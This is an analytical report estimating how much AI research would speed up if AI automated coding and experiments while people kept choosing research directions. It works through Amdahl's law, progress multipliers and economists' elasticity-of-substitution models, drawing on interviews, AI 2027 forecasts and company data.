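# How much faster AI research would go if implementation were automated and people still chose the directions

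## What is automated, and what stays human?

Machine-learning researchers look for better ways to build AI systems, such as new network designs, new training methods and better data. They work mostly by experiment: they think of a change, write the code for it, train a model with the change, compare that model with one without it, and use the result to decide what to try next.

AI systems now do much of the coding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Choosing what to try has been automated less. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were speeding up its research, but that "people still set our research priorities". How much faster would AI research go if machines did all of the coding and ran all of the experiments, while people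 still chose the directions? A large speedup would bring the benefits and dangers of advanced AI sooner, and Chan and colleagues point out that governments and other institutions would have less time to respond.

### One turn of the research cycle

Language models contain a mechanism, attention, that compares each word of a text with the other words, and the computation this takes grows steeply as texts get longer. Suppose a researcher has the idea that a model could skip most of these comparisons and lose little quality, a technique known as sparse attention. She has several other ideas and a limited number of chips, so she ranks her ideas and decides which variant to test first and on how large a model. Next she writes code to replace the attention mechanism in an existing program. The program crashes or trains a model that produces nonsense, so she debugs it. She then launches the training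 run and watches for hardware faults. Afterwards she analyses whether quality dropped, on which texts, and why, and uses what she learns to come up with her next idea.

David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about this cycle for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). Most thought planning was extremely important, because a badly chosen topic hurts all the work that follows, but they spent little dedicated time on it. Engineering and debugging took most of their time. One interviewee had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. One put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting all work after the code first failed.

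A company runs many of these cycles at once. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a leading laboratory. Most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with smaller warm-up runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work are tested at larger scale and eventually used in the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment.

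Implementation means writing the code for an experiment, debugging it, launching it and monitoring it. Direction-setting means choosing which problems and experiments to pursue, ranking them, and deciding what the results imply. Skill at direction-setting is called research taste, and is measured by how much progress a researcher gets from a given number of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same distinction, using the terms "experiment implementation" and "experiment selection". *When AI builds itself*, by the Claude developer Anthropic, similarly divides the work into engineering and research. The table shows this division alongside the outlook for automation that Owen drew from his interviews.

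| Step | Side of the division | Outlook in 2024, from Owen's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem or research direction | Direction-setting | Harder to automate |
| Planning and ranking experiments | Direction-setting | Unclear; interviewees disagreed on how formulaic it is |
| Writing a first working version | Implementation | Easier |
| Making the code fast and efficient | Implementation | Unclear |
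| Debugging | Mostly implementation | Easier |
| Organising a run across many machines | Implementation | Unclear; training data lacks many of the details |
| Monitoring runs | Implementation | Easier |
| Analysing results | Direction-setting | Harder |

### Steps that resist the division

Some bugs stop a program with an error message, and fixing them takes no research judgment. Others leave the program running and corrupt its results. One of Owen's interviewees described results that were plainly wrong mathematically, with no error anywhere in the code. To find the cause, a researcher has to form hypotheses and test them with small experiments, so debugging becomes research in its own right. Sometimes nothing was broken and the surprising result is a real finding. Delegating the work to an agent makes this harder. If the agent reports that a new architecture failed, the person choosing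 the next experiment needs to know whether the architecture failed or the agent made a mistake, a question another interviewee raised.

Two interviewees concluded that researchers must stay close to the implementation. One of them thought that good research on anything new includes writing the code yourself and working through every decision that comes up. If so, people who handed over implementation would lose some of the understanding they use to choose directions.

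These are the views of a few people in 2024, and practice has since changed. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams inside OpenAI had stopped holding office hours for researchers' technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. This is decent evidence that researchers can hand over ordinary debugging, but weaker evidence about silent errors, because nobody brings an unnoticed fault to office hours.

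The design of controls is also hard to classify. A control is a comparison that rules out a rival explanation. For example, if the model with sparse attention was also trained on more data, the extra data may account for its score. Recognising the need for a control takes judgement about evidence, which is part of setting directions, while coding the extra comparison is implementation. Published accounts divide the work differently. Owen and Chan et al. both include coding and debugging in "designing experiments". Kokotajlo and Lifland count the removal of rival explanations among the gains from automated coders, but count more careful, confounder-free design among the gains from automated researchers. They also count stopping an unpromising run early under both. One forecaster could therefore credit some of the speedup to implementation, and another could fairly credit the same part to taste.

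### Why implementation comes first

Kokotajlo and Lifland give two reasons for expecting AI to master implementation before direction-setting. First, models can learn from the large amount of code people have already written. Second, checking code takes little time or computing power, so developers can produce more training material automatically. A model attempts a task, a set of tests accepts or rejects the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the accepted ones. Research directions have no such test, because judging one means finding out whether the work contributed substantially to the field, which can take months and a lot of computing power.

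Owen's interviewees disagreed widely about the pace of automation, but all eight expected it to centre on implementation over the following five years. They doubted that AI could handle open-ended planning or ideas far from its training data, both of which matter most in forming hypotheses and interpreting results.

Neither reason covers every case. One interviewee spent much of their time on faults in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely describe, so data is not plentiful for all implementation work. Checking can also be difficult. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that nobody has an easy test for whether code faithfully captures a scientist's intent. On direction-setting, Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. That result fits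 the argument about checking, since benchmark scores show which predictions were right. It also suggests that parts of research taste may be trainable where there are records of how past experiments turned out.

In engineering, according to Anthropic, people still give Claude the goal but no longer need to give it the method, so Claude can already set direction on a small scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15% chance on the first AI that masters all research coding already being a complete AI researcher, or very close to one, partly because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. Assuming that implementation is fully automated while people set all the directions is therefore a simplification, but it isolates the effect of automating implementation, which seems likely to come first.

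### Four different speedups

People who claim that AI "speeds up research" by some factor may mean any of four quantities, and one of these can be large while another is small.

The narrowest measure is the time saved on one task, for example when an agent writes in an hour what took an engineer a day. Uplift is the gain in a worker's output or speed over the whole job. It is usually smaller, because the job includes meetings, reading and waiting, and because someone has to check what the agent produced. Four of Owen's interviewees mentioned the effort of inspecting unreliable work, which can cancel the time saved. Counts of activity are a less direct measure than uplift. Fortune reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. More experiments mean more progress only if researchers learn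 something from the added ones.

The progress multiplier measures how many times faster a whole laboratory's software progress runs with AI help than without it. Software progress means better algorithms and data, which give more capability from the same computing power. The pace of AI progress as a whole is a broader measure because it also includes the gains from using more computing power. When OpenAI published its narrower figures on agents, it warned that the overall pace would probably not keep up with those figures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

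The progress multiplier comes from AI 2027, a scenario of the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. An accompanying forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland defines the multiplier as the number of weeks the leading AI project would need without AI to match the algorithmic progress it makes in one week when using AI as it normally would. In both cases, the project may not significantly increase its computing power. Early in the scenario, the fictional leading company does in one week what would take a week and a half without AI, a multiplier of 1.5.

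Several details of the definition affect the number:

- The clock includes the time that experiments take to run, so fast coding alone does not guarantee a high multiplier.
- A project in the without-AI condition may still experiment on AI models and train on text they produce. It may not use them to choose experiments or write the code.
- The comparison project has the staff and computing power that earlier growth trends would have given it. Without this rule, a company could raise its multiplier by firing researchers.

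Every figure for the multiplier is an estimate, because no company runs a second copy of itself without AI for comparison.

The multiplier is also a relative speed. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the accelerated project would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

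### From software progress to overall progress

Researchers combine software and computing power into one quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a developer that uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much of it to reach the same performance. The developer's effective compute has then grown fourfold.

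Suppose that fourfold gain is one ordinary year of progress. It consists of two doublings, one from computing power and one from software. Now let AI raise the progress multiplier to 5 and leave the growth of computing power alone. The year brings five doublings from software and still one from computing power, six in place of two. Overall progress is 3 times as fast. In general, if *s* is the share of progress that comes from software and *m* is the progress multiplier,

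overall speedup = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*.

With an even split, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 25 makes it 13 times as fast.

Published figures differ in how they treat computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also assumes an even split between software and computing power, but in its model computing power stops growing. All progress must then come from software, so "3 years of progress in 1 year" requires six years' worth of software progress. Under that convention, a software multiplier of 5 gives 2.5 times the usual overall pace, compared with 3 times if computing power kept growing as usual.

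The even split is a rough assumption. Davidson and Houlden take effective compute to have grown about tenfold a year, so an even split would mean a factor of about 3.2 each from computing power and software. Epoch AI's best guess for software alone is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If computing power contributes 3.2 and software contributes between 2 and 50, a progress multiplier of 5 makes effective compute grow between 2.5 and 4.1 times as fast, and about 3.7 times as fast at the best guess.

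A harder problem is that some software improvements help more in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So part of what looks like software progress may come from growing computing power, which faster research would not accelerate. If, for illustration, half of the software share were of this kind, speeding up the other half fivefold would only double the overall pace. However, the experiments used small models, and applying the results to the largest training runs means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. An overall speedup of 3 is a reasonable central estimate for a software multiplier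 of 5, but the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

This report asks what the progress multiplier would be for a hypothetical laboratory where AI handles implementation and people choose the directions. The AI writes, debugs, launches and monitors any experiment a researcher asks for, almost at once and at negligible cost, which is close to what AI 2027 calls a superhuman coder. People choose the problems, rank the experiments, decide which controls matter, and judge whether a surprising result is worth pursuing. Computing power, including the part the laboratory spends on trying ideas, grows no faster than it would have without this automation, and a training run still occupies the chips for as long as its calculations require.

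## What ceiling does Amdahl's law set?

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine would bring limited gains, because some steps of a program have to run one after another and extra processors don't shorten them. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory where machines take over implementation and people keep doing everything else.

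### Adding up the time

Suppose a research project takes time *T*. Let *f* be the share of that time spent on implementation, and let *s* now stand for the factor by which AI speeds implementation up. Implementation used to take *fT* and now takes *fT*/*s*. Everything else still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one, *T* cancels and leaves

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

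As *s* grows, the term *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*). No improvement in implementation can push it higher.

In a hypothetical laboratory, a typical project takes 50 working days. Implementation takes 30 of them, or 60%, and the other 20 are spent choosing experiments, analysing results, reading and in meetings. If AI makes implementation 30 times as fast, those 30 days become one. The project then takes 21 days, a speedup of 50/21, or about 2.4. If implementation took no time, the project would take 20 days, only one day less, and the speedup would be 2.5.

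The answer changes a lot with the share of time that implementation took to begin with:

| Implementation's share of the time | Implementation 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 12.2 | 20 |

Anthropic quotes an employee who describes models that implement, test and evaluate people's ideas about ten times faster than before. Tenfold faster implementation gives a laboratory most of the possible gain if implementation is 60% of the work, but about a third of it if implementation is 95%. The ceiling depends only on the work left over, so halving that work doubles the ceiling. Small errors in measuring *f* therefore matter more when *f* is high. Raising *f* from 50% to 55% lifts the ceiling from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 90% to 95% lifts the ceiling from 10 to 20.

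These figures count only people's time. A researcher who finishes 2.5 times as many projects also needs enough chips to run 2.5 times as many experiments, and a laboratory with a fixed supply may not have them.

### How researchers spend their hours

For AI researchers, the evidence on *f* is thin. Only three of the eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories, and he relied on interviewees' descriptions of their work without timing it. Two of the eight predicted that within five years agents would implement experiments from a plain-language description. Owen inferred from what they said about how they spent their time that this could automate half or more of their current work. If *f* is one half, the ceiling is a twofold speedup.

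The interviews also show why it is hard to state a single share. Six people stressed communication and seven mentioned studying other people's work. Both take time, but neither is implementation or direction-setting. Senior people did less engineering because they managed others, and one interviewee said that AI staff who do no engineering are almost always managing people who do. Coding agents would save such a manager little typing, but if they replaced the engineers, much of the managing would disappear or become supervising agents.

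Later estimates are no more reliable. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, needed the share to estimate how much coding agents had helped Anthropic's researchers. He used 50%, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and said he was substantially uncertain about it. A much larger sample comes from a neighbouring profession. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper about chip design, cites a 2019 study of 5,928 software developers at Microsoft, who spent around 44% of their time on coding, fixing bugs, testing, documentation and code review. They would be 1.66 times as productive overall if all of that work were ten times as fast, and 1.8 times as productive if it were instantaneous.

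AI researchers could spend a larger share of their time on implementation than software developers do, because they also launch and monitor training runs. But if professional programmers spent less than half of their time on implementation, an average of 80% or 95% would be surprising for researchers, who also have to choose directions. A share of 50% to 60% seems the most reasonable assumption for a typical researcher, though some engineering-heavy teams are probably well above it.

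Records of work that AI already assists can mislead, because the share and the speedup must refer to the same starting point. In the invented laboratory, implementation falls from 30 days in 50 to one day in 21. Someone who first visited after the change would measure a share of about 5% and conclude that automating implementation could hardly help. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a real ten-day project that took about 80 hours of researcher time. Agents wrote all the content, but building and running the software pipeline still took 52.5% of the human hours. Framing the problem, designing the evaluation and interpreting the results took another 35%. Removing the remaining pipeline work would have made the project about 2.1 times as fast as it was with agents. We can't tell from the record how much time the agents had already saved.

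The opposite mistake is to treat a share of all work, including AI agents' work, as a share of people's working time before AI, which makes the ceiling far too high. Anthropic calls direction-setting a "single-digit fraction of work", which would put the ceiling somewhere between 11 and 100 if it were a share of that time. But Anthropic is describing a scenario in which people spend most of their time on this fraction while Claude handles the rest. Output figures are also a poor guide to how people used to divide their hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. A laboratory could hand all of its coding to AI even if coding had previously taken only half of its staff's hours.

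Measuring elapsed time gives yet another share. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed agents carrying out whole research projects. The average project took between 4 and 13 hours, depending on the agent, and experiments accounted for 67–83% of that time. A human researcher can work on something else while an experiment runs, so the wait does not use up her working hours, but it delays the result and her next decision.

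### The bet against Amdahl's law

A ceiling of 2 or 2.5 is far below the multipliers in AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a progress multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, which does all of the research work. They forecast 250 and 2,000 for the next two stages.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that such large speedups are possible only if almost every activity in AI development speeds up. Besides running experiments, the work includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. In the comments, the author gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but helps little with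 the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast. The author adds that in practice the law often starts to limit progress at speedups as small as twofold.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the definitions of the later milestones rule this out. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the best human researcher's entire job, including any part that would otherwise hold up the work, 30 times as fast. Even if it were only as good as a person at the ten stubborn activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, raising the limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, which needs no chips for experiments. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians all ran at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. He argued that computing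 power would be the serious limit in AI research. The post's author agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

That settles less about the superhuman coder, whose definition covers coding tasks but not coming up with ideas or ranking them. Greenblatt accepted that the objection about varied tasks applies to speedups at this stage, though he was unsure it would change the final forecast much. The stage matters because if one person had to choose every problem for his copied mathematicians and judge which of their theorems were worth building on, the copies would spend most of their time waiting for that person. The post's author similarly argued that a huge number of fast AIs that code well but choose badly might be worth little, and that people might still have to pick the experiments, as they do in a laboratory that has automated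 only implementation.

### Better experiments in the same time

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They report hearing people argue that if some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. They answer that time shares do not set such a limit, because the same hours can produce more valuable results. In their example, an AI is far better than people at selecting experiments but worse at implementing them. Implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, but progress could still more than double if the AI chooses much better experiments.

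The argument is easier to check with progress written as a product:

progress per year = experiments completed per year × average progress per experiment.

Amdahl's law limits only the first factor, the number of experiments. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, eliminating all the time spent outside implementation would at most double that number. But if better selection also made the average experiment three times as valuable, progress would be six times as fast, or three times as fast if no time were saved.

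This is a good reply to anyone who treats time shares as a general limit on AI research. The LessWrong post does not fully accept it, partly because AI development involves so many different activities that overall progress is not simply a product of two factors. The post also says that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, likely to appear well after AI can implement them. This second point is decisive when people still set the directions, because the reply needs AI that chooses better experiments. Here AI only codes better, so the average experiment stays roughly as valuable as human choices make it. The reply can therefore support a high multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, but it gives very little support to one for a superhuman coder.

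Better implementation does raise the second factor somewhat. Suppose bugs ruin one experiment in five, and flawless code would prevent this. The average experiment would then yield 1.25 times as much, which raises the ceiling for the invented laboratory from 2.5 to about 3.1. Better code can't raise it further, because it can recover only what bugs were destroying.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but they expect the bottlenecks to become discussing and analyzing results, planning the next experiment and waiting for experiments to run. If saved time were the only benefit, a fivefold overall speedup would require implementation to have taken 81% of project time. If it had taken half, the speedup would be just under 2. Anyone who accepts both the share of one half and the multiplier of 5 therefore has to believe that fast coding changes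 how laboratories do research, as well as how long each project takes.

### Different work once code is cheap

Such changes are plausible. Amdahl's law holds the amount of work in each step fixed. Chan and colleagues note that the tasks involved in AI research could change over time, and faster implementation gives people a reason to change them. In the invented laboratory, a researcher ranks her ideas carefully because a bad choice wastes six weeks of implementation. Once implementation takes a day, she can try several variants and spend less time deciding which should go first. If that halved the 20 days of other work, the project would take 11 days and the speedup would be about 4.5, even though people still made every research decision. Laboratories can also rearrange work between teams, for example by giving most of the chips to one team for a short time.

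Trying more variants adds work because somebody has to interpret the results. If the researcher tests four more variants and spends a day analysing each, the 11 days become 15 and the speedup falls to 3.3, even if writing the extra code takes no time.

Checking the agents' code can also reduce the speedup. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and according to the news site The Decoder, this has already happened at the company. Five days of checking per project would lengthen the invented laboratory's 21 days to 26 and cut its speedup from 2.4 to 1.9. AI can do part of the checking. When Anthropic looked back at past failures of claude.ai, it found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

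Automating implementation also makes it worth doing work that nobody did before. A researcher may skip a control that needs two weeks of coding if she is already fairly sure of the answer. If the coding takes minutes and chips are free, she may as well run it. Records of how people used to spend their time don't include this work, because nobody did it. In an engineering example from Anthropic, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes shouldn't be counted as four years of progress, because nobody had been willing to spend four years on them. They were presumably worth less than that to the company but more than the engineer's time spent overseeing them, which leaves a very wide range.

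Kwa gives a way to check whether laboratories actually change their mix of work, though he presents the analysis as his own opinion and some of his colleagues at METR dispute it. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. If coding used to take half of their time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then faster coding could at most double both the number of finished projects and the amount of code. With those fixed proportions, an eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had previously taken at least 87.5% of their time.

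Part of the increase may be padding. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 still leaves an increase of 4.4 times, more than double what fixed proportions would allow. So people are probably writing a lot of code they would once have gone without. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have built a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa suggests that such code might be only 5–20% as valuable as ordinary code.

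The growth in code is decent evidence that researchers do more than repeat their old projects faster, but much weaker evidence of how much more progress they make as a result. A laboratory where people set the directions can probably beat a ceiling of 2 or 2.5. The margin depends on how much additional code and experiments can make up for a fixed amount of human judgement.

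## What changes if one kind of research work can partly replace another?

Amdahl's law applies when every project needs coding and thinking in fixed proportions. In practice a researcher can trade one for the other, for example by testing three versions of sparse attention instead of thinking about which looks best.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one kind of work can replace another. If implementation becomes 1% cheaper relative to other research work, researchers use roughly σ% more implementation per unit of other work. At σ = 0 they never change the proportions, which Kwa compares to needing both left and right shoes. When σ is well above 1, one kind of work can largely replace the other, as margarine can replace butter.

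In an example from METR (2026), an engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (sets of code changes for colleagues to review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these figures. The first leaves out the benefit of rearranging the day, and the second counts each extra pull request as an hour of work, although the extra ones weren't worth writing when they took an hour. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, which means σ = 1, the gain is 41%.

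The differences between the figures grow with the speedup. When a pull request takes one hour instead of five, the figures become 67%, 124% and 200%. If coding is 30 times as fast, the assumption about substitution affects the result more than almost anything else.

### The task model

Economists extend this example to any number of tasks. Research output depends on the amount of work done on each task, and σ describes how easily more of one makes up for less of another. When AI makes some tasks faster, researchers move their time around until another hour would add the same amount to output wherever they spent it. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the resulting gain for two tasks. For any number of tasks it is

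speedup = (Σ θᵢ aᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

Here θᵢ is a task's share of costs before AI, which equals its share of working time if all hours cost the same. The factor aᵢ is how many times more productive work on the task has become, so aᵢ = 1 for a task that AI doesn't affect. The symbol Σ means the sum over all tasks.

In the hypothetical laboratory from earlier, implementation takes 60% of the time and becomes 30 times as fast. At σ = 0 both exponents are −1, so the formula becomes 1/(0.6/30 + 0.4), which is Amdahl's law and gives an overall speedup of 2.4, as before. At σ = 1/2 the exponents are −1/2 and −2. Dividing 0.6 by the square root of 30 gives 0.1095, adding 0.4 gives 0.5095, and raising that to the power −2 gives a speedup of 3.9. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but the speedup approaches 30^0.6, or 7.7, as σ approaches 1.

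| σ | Speedup with implementation 30 times as fast | Speedup with free implementation | Implementation's share of time after the 30-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 1/3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 1/2 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 7.7 | no limit | 60% |

If σ is below 1, the speedup still has a ceiling. As implementation becomes free, its term in the formula shrinks to zero and only the 0.4 remains, so the ceiling is 0.4^(−1/(1−σ)). All these figures assume the laboratory has enough chips for the additional experiments.

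Once implementation is free, researchers can spend all of their time on choosing, interpreting and discussing, which is 2.5 times as much as before. At σ = 0, that is the entire gain. The ceiling of 6.25 at σ = 1/2 also requires each hour of that work to produce 2.5 times as much progress as it used to, simply because unlimited experiments are available to support it. At σ = 1/3, each hour must produce about 1.6 times as much. At σ = 1, there is no limit to how much additional code can add to an hour of human thought, which is hard to believe when a person still has to make sense of the results.

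Some research probably comes close to σ = 1. A team looking for the best settings for a known training method can replace careful reasoning with a broad search and keep the settings that score highest on a benchmark. This is harder for a team trying to understand why a model deceives its users, because the team can't work out which question to ask just by running more experiments. A laboratory does both kinds of work, so its σ is an average that depends on its projects.

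The cost shares have to be measured before AI is introduced. In Cunningham's tables, AI makes a task five times as fast. If the task took 10% of working time before AI, output rises by 8.7% at σ = 0 and by 40% at σ = 2. If it takes 10% of working time after AI, output rises by 40% at σ = 0 and by 8.7% at σ = 2. At σ = 1, AI doesn't change the share, so the gain is 17.5% either way.

### Weak links

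When σ is below 1, economists call the tasks weak links, because the scarcest ones limit total output. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to an entire economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They assume that output combines many goods with σ below 1, and that people make each good until its production is automated.

Automation has two opposing effects on the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. Automating more goods raises that share. But as machines accumulate, the goods they make become cheap, and buyers don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so these goods take a shrinking share of spending. The economist William Baumol described the same pattern in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, become a smaller part of the economy, while those that improve slowly become a larger part. In one case that Aghion and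 his co-authors work through, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining goods every year. The fraction of goods made by people shrinks toward zero, but people still earn around two-thirds of all income, and growth stays steady. Aghion and his co-authors add that the same forces can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

With σ = 1/2, the laboratory's researchers get through almost 11 times as much implementation as before, but the share of their time they spend on it falls from 60% to 21%. They spend most of their time on work AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same effect on a larger scale. In its scenario, the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, so those tasks take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine how fast it can go.

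In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used for tasks already automated. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, and much less came from improving machines that did the same tasks.

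A laboratory where AI does all of the implementation and nothing else has a fixed set of automated tasks of this kind, so further improvements in coding agents would add little to its pace after the initial jump. The exact percentage deserves less trust than the pattern. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, they identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic, and they assume from the start that σ is below 1. Their result is also about decades of growth, so it doesn't rule out a large initial jump.

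### A model of research itself

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea of weak links directly to research. He models a laboratory with a fixed budget and many tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. The laboratory spends its money wherever it buys the most progress. Three quantities determine how much AI helps: the share of tasks that machines can do, how much better and cheaper they are than people at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which is another way of expressing σ. His result for a gain in machine productivity has the same form as the formula above.

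Jones works through several examples at σ = 1/2. About a third of US research spending goes to things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything this third pays for, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But the third includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators, and AI improves few of these. If infinitely productive AI did only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

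The gains become much larger when machines also take over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks raises the limit to 4 times the original pace, and automating 90% raises it to 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

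At σ = 1/2, the ceiling on the speedup is one over the square of the share of work left to people, so halving that share quadruples the ceiling. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling would only double. In the invented laboratory, if AI also took over half of the work outside implementation, the ceiling would rise from 6.25 to 25. A higher σ therefore raises the value of automating direction-setting even more than it raises the value of automating implementation.

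Jones equates Amdahl's law with σ = 1/2, although in the formula above σ = 0 gives Amdahl's law. Which value matches the law depends on whether people change tasks. If σ = 1/2 and everyone in the laboratory keeps dividing their time as before, the speedup is 2.4, the same as Amdahl's law gives. Letting people move to the remaining tasks raises it to 3.9. If σ = 0, the speedup reaches 2.4 only because people spend their former coding hours on other work. If nobody moved, the laboratory would gain nothing, because nobody would have time to interpret the additional experiments.

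Moving people between tasks may be harder in reality than in the model. Jones assumes for simplicity that people are equally productive at every task. An excellent engineer who switches from writing code to choosing research directions may have mediocre research taste, in which case an hour of her time would be worth less than the formula implies.

### Evidence on the value of σ

Jones bases σ = 1/2 mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how a research team's output depends on its members in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in every field and about 1/2 in the median field. The evidence is extensive, but it shows how well one colleague can make up for another, and the value for how well code can make up for judgement may not be close to that.

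In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) writes that inverting a single large matrix by hand, a step in statistical analysis, would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much, he argues, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The example counts against values of σ well above 1, for which the formula would give an enormous gain, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1/2 and 1. That choice decides whether there is a limit to the laboratory's speedup. Economists used to spend little time inverting huge matrices. If the task took 1% of their time, a millionfold speedup would raise their output by 2% at σ = 1/2 and by only 15% at σ = 1, and nobody could tell these apart by looking at the history of economics.

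Kwa's analysis of the code that Anthropic's staff merge is closer to this case. He assumes that coding used to take half of their time and works out which combinations of σ and coding speed could produce the reported eightfold increase in code. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and people would now spend 3.5% of their time on it. At σ = 0.5, it would be 23 times as fast and take 17% of their time, and at σ = 1, it would be 8 times as fast and still take half. Kwa considers it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and takes more than 17% of people's time, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

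This bound is less certain than it sounds. If part of the increase in code is padding and the real growth was 4.4-fold, a coding share of 17% would correspond to a σ of about 0.4. The method also assumes that people divide their time in the way that is best for research, but Kwa says that some may write more code because it has become fun, which would make σ look higher than it is.

Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up work that can replace other work, which would mean a σ above 1. He says they help him finish 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but the extra work is largely fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that he would otherwise have skipped, so his output doesn't double. He imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take eight hours without AI. If he also spent five minutes a day on reviews before AI, σ is 1, and the formula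 gives a gain of about 5%.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take up only because AI has made it quick. One of the two researchers had built essentially no personal apps when each might have taken him months, but he began building them once an AI model could produce a working app in one go. Like the barely useful code at METR, such work adds much more to output than to value.

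Cunningham also warns against using a constant σ when the time savings are large. Running a second or third variant of an experiment may replace a good deal of deliberation, while running a hundredth replaces hardly any. If so, σ falls as implementation takes less time, and the figures for a 30-fold gain are more trustworthy than the upper limits for implementation that takes no time.

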